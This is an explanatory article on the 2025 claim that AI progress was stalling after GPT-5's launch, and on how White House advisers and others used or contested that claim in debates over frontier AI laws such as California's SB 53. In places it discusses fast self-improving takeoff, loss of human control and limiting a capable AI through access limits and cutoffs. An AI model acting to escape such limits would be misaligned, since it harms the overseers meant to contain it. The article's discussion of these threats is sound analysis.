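# The 2025 AI slowdown narrative in arguments against AI safety regulation

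## What was the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

The AI slowdown narrative is the claim, common from August 2025, that progress in artificial intelligence was stalling. It spread after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-5 model on 7 August 2025 to a disappointed reception. In the following weeks, two White House advisers wrote that predictions of an imminent leap to machines far cleverer than people had proved wrong. Opponents of regulation concluded that if no leap was coming, the United States did not need special rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. Supporters of such rules replied that one product launch was poor evidence of how fast AI was advancing, and that policy should be based on measured trends.

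### The GPT-5 launch

Much of the disappointment came from the name. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, improved so much on GPT-3 that people began to use "GPT-5" as shorthand for the whole next generation of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*. People also had a technical reason to expect a large improvement. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and OpenAI had increased the computing power for that stage about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, gave those figures in a comment included in *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. He added that GPT-5 was not an increase of that size.

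OpenAI did little to lower expectations. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company called the system "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Yet some of the improvement had already reached the public. In April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed GPT-5 and released o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. GPT-5 was therefore less of a surprise in August to people who had been using o3 since the spring.

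GPT-5 combined a fast model that answered most questions, a reasoning model that took the hard ones, and a program called a router that chose between them for each query. A request for a recipe would normally go to the fast model, while a user who typed "think hard about this" could expect the slower reasoning model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* lists the fast model as the replacement for GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the replacement for o3, both of which OpenAI already offered. The Center for AI Safety judged that GPT-5 consolidated features OpenAI had developed since GPT-4.

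GPT-5's launch went badly for reasons mostly unrelated to the models' capabilities. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists misleading performance graphs, usage limits, a malfunctioning router and the unexpected withdrawal of older models from ChatGPT. The router fault was important because it could send difficult questions to the weaker model. Many users also disliked the new system's manner. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, described complaints that it was colder than GPT-4o, including one from a Reddit user who mourned the old model as their only friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. Altman admitted the mistakes to reporters and said the company had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

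A separate complaint was about the pace of AI. GPT-5 was barely ahead of its competitors on some tests and behind them on others, and some observers took this as a sign that the whole field was nearing a limit. "We are seeing the plateau," wrote François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's methods, saw diminishing returns. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage answered that many of these judgments wrongly assumed GPT-5 was a much larger model than its predecessors. If OpenAI had not tried another hundredfold increase in scale, the result could not show that such an increase would fail. The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The Center for AI Safety found no step change over OpenAI's models of a few months earlier, but a clear one over GPT-4 as it stood in 2023.

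These qualifications spread less widely than the headlines. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, published about a week later, predicted that policymakers would adopt the slowdown narrative and treat preparation for advanced AI as less urgent. It cited Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that gradual releases give people and institutions time to adjust. On that theory, politicians learn what AI can do from public releases, so a clumsy release can mislead them.

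### The two White House advisers

David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host, was President Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, a job the press usually called "AI czar". Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the senior White House policy adviser on AI. Both helped make policy and had a public platform. According to the National Law Review, Sacks shared primary responsibility for the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 with Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Krishnan worked on a national framework for regulating AI and announced that he would leave at the end of June 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Reuters also reported that Sacks had stepped down in March 2026 to co-chair the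 president's council of science and technology advisers.

On 9 August 2025, two days after the launch, Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a pejorative for people who think advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. His evidence was that the leading models were bunching together, whereas the doomers, by his account, had predicted that one would pull far ahead. He acknowledged that "this could change", and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) included that qualification. Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved.

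By late August, Fortune (2025) described a "vibe shift" in the industry. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years, but he was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman machines.

### Terms

**Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An example would be a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software about as well as the firm's staff. People disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify, and some avoid the term. Altman called it "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025, and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI".

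**Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A person can expect AGI but doubt superintelligence. Lisa Su, the head of the chip company AMD, said in August 2025 that she believed in AGI but not in AI smarter than people.

**Takeoff** is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It would be fast if it took a couple of months and slow, or gradual, if it took ten years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite self-improvement, since an AI that can do AI research could design a better successor, which could then design a better one still.

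A **timeline** is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Schmidt's "three to five years" was a timeline, and it implied nothing about takeoff. Someone may expect AGI within three years followed by a gradual takeoff, or AGI in thirty years followed by an abrupt one. Krishnan's post was about timelines, while Sacks's was mainly about takeoff. Evidence that AGI is further off than people thought does not by itself show that takeoff will be slow.

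A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. GPT-4 was one in spring 2023 but not by August 2025. Laws need a more precise test, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation. The bill that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The definition also covers models made by "distillation", which transfers a frontier model's knowledge to another model, if the computing for that costs more than $5 million.

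**Catastrophic risk** is the risk of mass death or comparable damage from AI, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. An example of misuse would be a terrorist group using a model's expert guidance to make and release a deadly virus. A California bill of 2025 set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident or course of conduct. New York's bill set nearly the same threshold for what it called "critical harm". Both thresholds are far below human extinction, which is what the word "doomer" usually brings to mind.

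In the slowdown narrative, "slowdown" refers to the factual claim that AI progress was losing pace on its own. During 2026, the word was also common in calls to slow AI deliberately, for instance through an agreement among governments to pause the training of larger models. People who want a deliberate slowdown generally think AI is moving too fast, whereas the slowdown narrative served as an argument for leaving the industry alone.

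### The law in early August 2025

Frontier regulation means rules for developers of frontier models, such as requirements for published safety plans, incident reports, audits or, in the strictest proposals, official approval before release. No federal statute of this kind existed when GPT-5 appeared. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (4 June 2025), a briefing for legislators, found that Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI and had mostly passed narrower provisions.

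The main federal effort that summer was to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump's tax and spending bill had contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. This was a form of preemption, which is federal action that overrides or blocks state law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium through an amendment by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Sacks and Kratsios had both supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority for technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Sacks's opposition to state rules therefore predates GPT-5. Three weeks after the vote, the AI Action Plan proposed a milder measure, steering federal AI money away from states with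 "burdensome" AI rules, though Construction Dive reported that it also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws".

California had the most prominent bill. In 2024 its legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model, to be able to shut the model down, and to submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he convened experts to advise on them.

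SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, followed that group's report and required much less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the bill a "light-touch approach". Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and tell the state's attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The bill would legally protect employees who reported dangers. It did not prescribe what a safety protocol must contain. Committee amendments added yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, and exempted companies with revenue below $100 million.

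According to the same analysis, opponents of AI safety rules were already arguing before GPT-5 came out that the evidence was too thin to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. As a counterargument, the analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which acknowledged that early measures might prove unnecessary but warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jumped. Opponents of regulation could then cite the disappointing GPT-5 as further support for their position.

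SB 53 was still before the California legislature when the model appeared. The state Senate had passed it 37–0 in May, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows it with the Assembly's appropriations committee from 17 July, with the next hearing on 20 August. New York's RAISE Act, which would require large developers to have a safety plan, was further along, having passed both houses on 12 June. Its sponsor compared such plans to seatbelts and airbags in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025). According to the tracking service Open States, the legislature did not deliver the bill to the governor until 9 December. So neither governor had yet decided on their state's bill when the talk of a slowdown began.

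### The argument in brief

The argument against frontier regulation began with the claim that people who warned of catastrophe expected a fast takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of its rivals and soon become a "godlike superintelligence", as Sacks put it in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval. The second premise was that this had not happened by August 2025, when several companies had models of similar ability and the year's most eagerly awaited release had been a modest advance. The conclusion was that the warnings were wrong, no catastrophe was coming, and the country could do without frontier rules, since they exist to prevent one. This follows only if those who gave the warnings had really based them on a sudden leap, if the summer of 2025 was a fair test of whether one would come, and if nothing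 short of a leap could do harm on the scale that the California and New York bills describe.

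## What did the White House advisers claim?

Sacks's post of 9 August 2025 was about 600 words long, and most of it was about competition among AI companies. He referred only to "the latest releases of AI models" and did not name GPT-5. He argued that AI was improving in a way that people who expected a catastrophe had not foreseen, and he did not write that progress had stalled.

### The prediction and the evidence against it

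Sacks said the "Doomer narratives" depended on a fast takeoff led by a single self-improving model. He did not name anyone who had predicted this. He gave three observations against the prediction in the text that Marginal Revolution reprinted.

One claim was that the leading models were getting similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. If one model had begun to improve itself, its scores should have been moving away from the others.

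Sacks also pointed out that companies kept leapfrogging each other with new versions, which he said "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He later gave the example of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which passed ChatGPT and then fell behind OpenAI's next release. This adds to the evidence from benchmark scores, because rivals might be level at a given moment when the leader has only just started to pull away, but if the lead keeps changing, no company has yet turned a lead into a bigger one.

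His remaining observation was specialization. Models were developing different strengths, for instance in coding, mathematics or personality, and no single one was becoming "all-knowing".

All of this evidence compares models with each other and does not show how fast the field as a whole was moving. If every company's best model had doubled in ability overnight, the models would still have been clustered. Sacks therefore did not contradict himself when he praised strong improvement in quality, usability and value for money, which he called "the stuff of great engineering". He added that "Oppenheimer has left the building", dismissing the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb.

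He admitted that the situation could change. He also wrote that nothing guaranteed that AI capabilities would stay spread among several companies, and that the market might shrink to a few of them once the investment boom ended.

### The "Goldilocks" situation

Sacks called the state of the industry "Goldilocks", meaning that it lay between two extremes. In November he described these as an imminent superintelligence beyond human control and a financial bubble in which "the whole thing is fake".

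In the August post he supported the label mainly with the number of competitors. He wrote that five major American companies were competing on frontier models, which brought out the best in everyone and helped the United States win the AI race. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, found it unclear which five he meant and named eight candidates: Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

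Sacks also valued competition for a political reason. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power, in which governments use companies' "Trust & Safety" departments to censor people. He cited the Twitter Files, internal documents about Twitter's moderation decisions and its contacts with officials. He argued that such an alliance would be harder to form with several strong private companies than with a single winner. According to Axios, the post's main message was that capable competing models were spreading power around, so the fear that one would dominate looked far-fetched.

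Sacks expected open-source models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, to spread power further. He estimated that they offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability of the best models at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. Chinese companies had committed to open source, and he wanted more American companies to do the same. In November he added that open source would give people an alternative even if the market for closed models consolidated.

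In the rest of the "Goldilocks" passage, Sacks predicted that general-purpose models would supply the basic capability and smaller companies would build specialized applications on top of them, so that no single superintelligence would capture all the value. He also saw a division of labor between people and AI models. The models, he wrote, were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that they did not choose their own goals. A person had to give the model context, write detailed prompts, check the output and usually repeat the process several times.

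From this he concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". The early evidence on jobs was mixed. Lichtenberg cited a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that found layoffs were up 140 percent in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". In December Sacks cited the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no discernible disruption to the labor market in the 33 months since ChatGPT came out.

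### The passage from Balaji Srinivasan

Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan to show why clustering was reassuring. Srinivasan had written that many factions had models of similar capability, so people should expect a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" rather than one dominant AGI that destroys everyone. This adds a claim about safety, that groups with comparable AI can hold each other in check, to the observation that no model had pulled ahead. Sacks offered no separate argument for that claim.

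The passage comes from a list of ideas about AI that Balaji Srinivasan published in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. The title contrasts many strong models with a single all-powerful one. Sacks also borrowed Srinivasan's phrase "middle-to-middle", which means that AI does the middle of a task while people prompt it at the start and verify the result at the end.

Srinivasan was describing the AI of the day, and he allowed that researchers might overcome its limitations. In the same list, he wrote that "killer AI" already existed in the form of drones and that every country was pursuing it. He argued that people had less reason to worry about chatbots and image generators.

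### Tyler Cowen's endorsement

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted Sacks's post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. Unlike many people that week, Cowen said he liked GPT-5. He agreed with Sacks because he thought the model did not suggest that the more extreme scenarios for AI, utopian or destructive, were right, "quite the contrary". He found the replies beneath Sacks's post "rather unconvincing" but did not explain why, and he did not mention regulation.

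Cowen's comment shows that a person could accept Sacks's conclusion without being disappointed by GPT-5, since Sacks's view of the industry implied that the product would be useful and similar to its competitors.

### Sacks on regulation later in 2025

Sacks did not explicitly argue against frontier regulation in his August post. He came closest when he warned about government censorship, but that warning concerned what AI might be made to tell people, not safety plans or incident reports. He connected his views on AI progress and regulation in interviews and podcasts that autumn.

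The first of these was an episode of All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, recorded soon after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI bill. In the transcript, Speak's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, Sacks recalls that safety advocates used to compare AI to nuclear weapons and AI chips to plutonium. He thought the comparison had misled policymakers into thinking they could confine AI to two or three companies. By then, he said, there were five major American companies with closed models, eight major Chinese models and many startups, and most uses of AI were benign. He did not deny the national security risk, but argued that since AI would spread anyway, the question was how to respond to that risk.

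Sacks then called SB 53 "very concerning". He acknowledged that it was less burdensome than SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and that if California's reporting requirements were the only ones, the red tape "wouldn't be so bad". He objected that fifty states might each create their own reporting system, with different deadlines and different officials to report to, which would be a trap for startups. He also expected California to go further, since the bill's author, Scott Wiener, and his allies were preparing 17 more AI bills. On misuse, Sacks said that a cyberattack was already illegal and would remain so if the attacker used an AI model.

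Sacks gave a fuller account in an interview with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and their colleague Erik Torenberg. The firm's episode page, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), is dated 3 November, and StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026) includes a transcript. Sacks repeated his points about clustering and leapfrogging and called them "the opposite of what was predicted". He also sensed that people in Silicon Valley were "pulling back" from the idea of imminent AGI. His example was the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently said that AGI was at least a decade away.

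Torenberg asked about Sam Altman's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028. Such systems are central to many accounts of a fast takeoff, in which a company automates one researcher and runs a million copies, which then produce superintelligence. Sacks objected that human researchers set objectives and change direction when something fails, which he thought AI could not do. He thought a system able to do the whole job might already have to be AGI, in which case automated researchers could not be the means of reaching it. But he was only "a little bit skeptical", and said that nobody could predict what would happen beyond five or ten years.

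In the same interview, Sacks criticized frontier rules more strongly than he had on All-In. He described SB 53 as a first step toward requiring companies to get permission from Washington before releasing a model. SB 53 does not require this, so he was objecting to what he expected to follow. He said that approval could take months or years, while companies released new models every three or four months, and that the United States could lose its lead over China because of the delay. He also accused Anthropic of encouraging fear of AI as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, in which an established company uses regulation to shut out smaller rivals. He said Anthropic denied this.

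Near the end of the interview, he linked the failed forecasts to the politics of regulation. He argued that the political left needs a looming catastrophe to justify controlling the economy, and that AI was replacing climate change in that role. He said climate campaigners had been discredited by their "own catastrophic predictions", and he suspected the same would happen to AI "doomerism" within a few years. But he said he was not claiming that the country needed no regulation.

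Sacks also questioned where the demand for regulation came from. Fortune (2025) reported a November post in which he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by a few wealthy donors. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. This argument was about the advocates' funding and did not depend on how fast AI was advancing.

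By December, Sacks was treating catastrophe as remote. In *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, Hewitt (2025) asked him whether advanced civilizations inevitably destroy themselves with their own technology. Sacks said the idea was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". He said a chatbot was more like a better web search and had no mind or objective of its own. He again called SB 53 burdensome and defended the executive order against state AI laws that President Trump had just signed. Asked whether Congress should create an agency for AI, he leaned toward letting existing agencies handle AI in their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration might do for drug development, but said the administration had not decided.

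Sacks's stated reasons for opposing SB 53 were mostly that it would duplicate paperwork, harm startups and weaken the US position against China. Those drawbacks do not depend on how close superintelligence is. The failed prediction was relevant to the law's benefits, because a rule may justify a great deal of paperwork if it prevents a catastrophe, but none if the danger is imaginary.

### Krishnan on imminent AGI

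In a post on X in the weeks after the GPT-5 launch, Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Critics were already quoting these words by early September 2025, though one online summary attributes them to a 2026 interview with the Financial Times.

Krishnan gave no evidence in the post and did not explain what he meant by "imminent", though he promised to write about the subject separately. GPT-5 was directly relevant if he meant the next few months, since it showed what the best-known AI company had ready for release. If he meant 2027 or 2030, a disappointing model could make the forecasts less likely but could not disprove them, because those dates had not arrived.

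His public remarks that September were mostly about trade. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) described him dismissing fears of unchecked AI development at a Politico conference on 16 September. The next day he said the administration would judge the race with China by "market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), meaning the share of the world that uses American chips, models and applications.

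In December he returned to forecasts, writing that "timelines keep expanding", a remark Transformer listed in *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). Forecasters had indeed been moving their dates back. The best-known case was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI reaches AGI in 2027 with disastrous results. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said late in the year that his group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". Krishnan noticed this and, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, was angry at having been sold a false story.

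"Timelines keep expanding" is a more modest claim than "effectively proven wrong". A forecaster who moves a date from 2027 to 2030 may still think AGI is close. Transformer made a similar point by citing Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, who had observed in April that a "short" timeline once meant decades, but by 2025 some people in the field called even ten years long.

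### The argument in numbered steps

Neither adviser made the whole argument in one place, so the version below combines Sacks's statements from August to December 2025 and fills the gaps in the way most favorable to him.

1. People who warned of an AI catastrophe based their warnings on a fast takeoff, in which one model improves itself and leaves all others behind. Sacks stated this in August.
2. If such a takeoff had begun, the leading model would be drawing away from its rivals, and they would be unable to overtake it. He stated this in August, in his remark about leapfrogging.
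3. The leading models were in fact close together, kept overtaking each other and were developing different strengths. He stated this in August.
4. No fast takeoff had therefore begun, and one was less likely to begin soon than the warnings suggested. He stated the first half. The second half is implied, though he supported it in November by arguing that AI could not yet do a researcher's whole job.
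5. While several companies have similar models, and while AI depends on people to set its goals and check its work, no single company or machine can take control. He stated the parts of this in August, partly in Srinivasan's words, and implied the conclusion.
6. Existing laws and agencies can deal with the remaining dangers, such as cyberattacks by criminals. He implied this in the autumn, when he said that such attacks were already illegal and that he preferred to rely on existing agencies.
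7. The main benefit of frontier regulation would be to prevent the kind of catastrophe that a fast takeoff might cause. This is implied throughout, and he never argued for it.
8. Frontier regulation has serious costs, especially for startups and for the country's position against China. He stated this repeatedly in the autumn.
9. The United States should therefore do without frontier regulation unless signs of a takeoff appear. He stated his opposition to SB 53 and to government approval of models. The exception is implied by his admission that the situation could change.

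In this form, the argument's conclusion would stand even if GPT-5 was not a failure and AI kept improving quickly, as long as the companies stayed close together and the other steps held. A model that pulled far ahead of its rivals would undermine the argument.

Krishnan's claim suggests a different argument for a similar conclusion. If AGI is many years away, legislators can wait until they know more about it before writing rules. That argument does depend on the pace of progress, and it would hold even if one company had a commanding lead. Krishnan did not make it explicitly in 2025. He said that belief in imminent AGI had done harm, but did not say which policies it had harmed.

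## What policy conclusions did others draw from slower progress?

Krishnan never spelled out the argument that legislators could wait because AGI was far off. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, came close to doing so in attacking the *AI 2027* scenario. It argued that AI progress was slowing and that the greater risk might lie in regulating AI "as if science fiction were science fact". Others saw the same apparent slowdown and called for more regulation. The two researchers whose skeptical essay about AI gained readers after GPT-5's release supported some of the kinds of rules that Sacks opposed.

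### Slower progress as a reason to hold back

City Journal began its case by noting that fields such as physics and chemistry advance quickly at first, then slow down as the remaining problems get harder. It suggested that AI might already have reached that stage, and borrowed an explanation from the economist Robin Hanson. If the computing power that different tasks require ranges over many orders of magnitude, each doubling moves the field only one more step along that range, so exponential growth in computing would produce steady rather than accelerating progress.

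City Journal weighed this against the cost of regulation. It cited Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, who put the cost of complying with existing AI rules at between $4 billion and $177 billion. He also found that a single federal reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours. City Journal argued that such burdens fall hardest on startups, and that proposals such as licensing AI developers or restricting their computing power would add to them.

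The estimate's upper end is more than forty times its lower end, so it shows little except that compliance costs something. The proposals that City Journal mainly criticized were also stricter than the bills then before the states, since SB 53 would neither license developers nor limit their computing. The essay does not mention GPT-5, so it is evidence that people were using a slowdown to argue against regulation, but not that the August launch persuaded anyone.

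Few people in the industry seem to have publicly linked slower progress to the case against regulation. Most business commentary on GPT-5 drew conclusions about business. In *GPT-5 is terrible*, the AI founder and investor Lewis Liu welcomed a plateau because startups could build products without worrying that the next model would make them obsolete. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, called GPT-5 an incremental advance in the Washington Examiner's *Chat GPT-5 is more about technology diffusion than innovation* (2025) and urged organizations to train their staff to use it. Neither argued that the model made regulation less necessary.

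Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, came closer to citing slow progress as a reason not to regulate in a podcast interview in early 2026. He thought an all-powerful "god AI" was very far away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. TechSpot reported that he also said no company should ask governments for more AI regulation. But the reason he gave was that executives who do so are "deeply conflicted" and are looking after their own companies, an objection that would apply equally if AI were advancing quickly. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia's hardware powers the industry. He was still warning Washington about "science fiction" fears in July 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), this time arguing that overreaction could slow adoption and make the United States less competitive.

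Private conversations in Washington may have gone further. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an August 2025 reply to the slowdown narrative, quoted the AI safety advocate Dave Kasten, who was struck by how widely people there were discussing what would follow from GPT-5's "failure". It also cited a think-tank researcher who told the Financial Times that the administration was helping other countries adopt American AI, probably because it had come to doubt an abrupt takeoff. That remark directly links views about takeoff to policy, but the policy was export promotion rather than safety regulation.

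Opponents of AI regulation had called it premature even without a slowdown. In April 2025, four months before GPT-5, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025) urged Congress to use a moratorium to prevent "premature" AI regulation.

### Karpathy's ten-year estimate

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was at least a decade away. "Overall, the models are not there," he said. He was most critical of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running software with little supervision. He thought companies were exaggerating what agents could do, and that benchmarks and demonstrations gave an inflated impression of AI's abilities.

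Much of the reaction was about money. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, quoted the head of a prediction-market company who thought that if this interview did not end the AI boom, nothing would. Karpathy wrote afterwards that his ten-year forecast should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI", and described the remaining problems as difficult but surmountable.

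Sacks cited the estimate in the November interview in which he criticized SB 53, though he did not present it as a reason to oppose the bill. It would have been a weak reason, because a law passed in 2025 could easily still be in force ten years later. Karpathy also warned that badly made agents could fill software with poor code and lead to more vulnerabilities and security breaches. That danger comes from unreliable systems that companies are already selling. A legislator who accepted everything Karpathy said could reasonably start with the security of agents and leave superintelligence for later.

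### Slower progress as a reason to regulate

In *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), published two weeks after GPT-5's launch, career coach and consultant Said Kaymakci argued that the industry needed much stronger rules whether or not AGI was close. He had long worried that overregulation would slow innovation and help China, but GPT-5 changed his mind.

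If AI had reached a plateau, Kaymakci wrote, then Altman's talk of approaching AGI had attracted huge investments on a false promise, which might amount to securities fraud if OpenAI knew better. Venture capitalists had put almost $300 billion into AI since 2023, and ordinary people's pensions depended on technology stocks. Customers were also exposed, because OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without warning and disrupted the routines people had built around them. Kaymakci found it even more alarming if OpenAI was close to AGI, because a company that had mishandled a product launch would be in charge of a far more dangerous technology.

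He called for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a federal AI safety board that could pause or recall dangerous systems, much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees drugs. He also wanted companies to give notice before withdrawing a model and to face clear liability for disruption.

The plateau supports only some of these proposals. Misled investors are a reason to enforce securities law, and stranded customers are a reason to require notice. The proposed board, which could recall a dangerous model, addresses the other possibility, that AGI is coming. For that risk, Kaymakci relied on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AGI could wipe out humanity, a figure that GPT-5's poor reception did not support.

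Gary Marcus also cited AI's limits as a reason to regulate it, including in a New York Times essay in September 2025. In a talk the following month, he said that society had organized itself around a single experimental technology. *Govern or be governed* (Zuckerman, 2025) records his complaint that people were planning labor, diplomacy and security policy on the assumption that chatbots can think. Marcus thought the systems were terrible at handling new situations with little information. On this view, weak AI can be dangerous because people trust it with work it cannot do.

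Marcus did not think a distant AGI made safety research less urgent either. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blamed predictions of imminent AGI for making AI companies more powerful than they deserved to be. But he agreed with the people he was criticizing about the need to prepare, and thought even 10 or 20 years was not long.

He and Sacks therefore disagreed about whom the talk of AGI had helped. Sacks thought it fed the demand for regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought it discouraged regulation, because governments treated the race to AGI as unstoppable and had "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affected people's lives. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* described both the Biden and Trump administrations as enablers of American AI companies in that race. If the institute is right, a loss of faith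 in AGI should make governments less lenient toward the industry.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offered the most developed alternative to both the slowdown narrative and the fear of superintelligence. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI resembled electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control.

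They rejected a fast takeoff without assuming that AI models would stop improving. Their argument distinguishes three stages, each with its own limits on speed: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organizations gradually change how they work. For example, factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

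Safety also limits how quickly organizations adopt AI. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expected errors like this to keep organizations cautious wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

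They accepted that AI might one day improve its own methods very quickly, but thought better design could not remove obstacles outside the system, such as the time it takes to test a drug on people or reorganize a firm. They also distinguished an AI's capability from its power to affect the world, and argued that people could limit its power even as its capability grew. For example, a company could give a system access only to the data it needs and install automatic cutoffs.

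This argument differs from Sacks's, which depended on no model pulling far ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such a lead and still expect society to change slowly. Their argument is weakest in assuming that institutions could restrain a much more capable AI. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, challenged that assumption. It disputed both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it safely without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor later conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve self-improvement.

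### Resilience and the rules they support

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to pursue resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrasted it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download.

"AI as Normal Technology" argued that nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models was already widespread, and falling costs would force governments to use ever more intrusive enforcement. It also argued that nonproliferation could increase the danger. If most of the economy relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

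Restricting the model also often puts the defense in the wrong place. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a criminal trying to steal passwords, but an email filter can look for signs of fraud when the message arrives. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to guard against biological weapons by controlling purchases of dangerous materials. They thought AI tools for finding software flaws tended to help defenders more than attackers, and they opposed restricting those tools unless that changed.

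They also objected on grounds of political legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They considered estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too poorly grounded to settle the matter.

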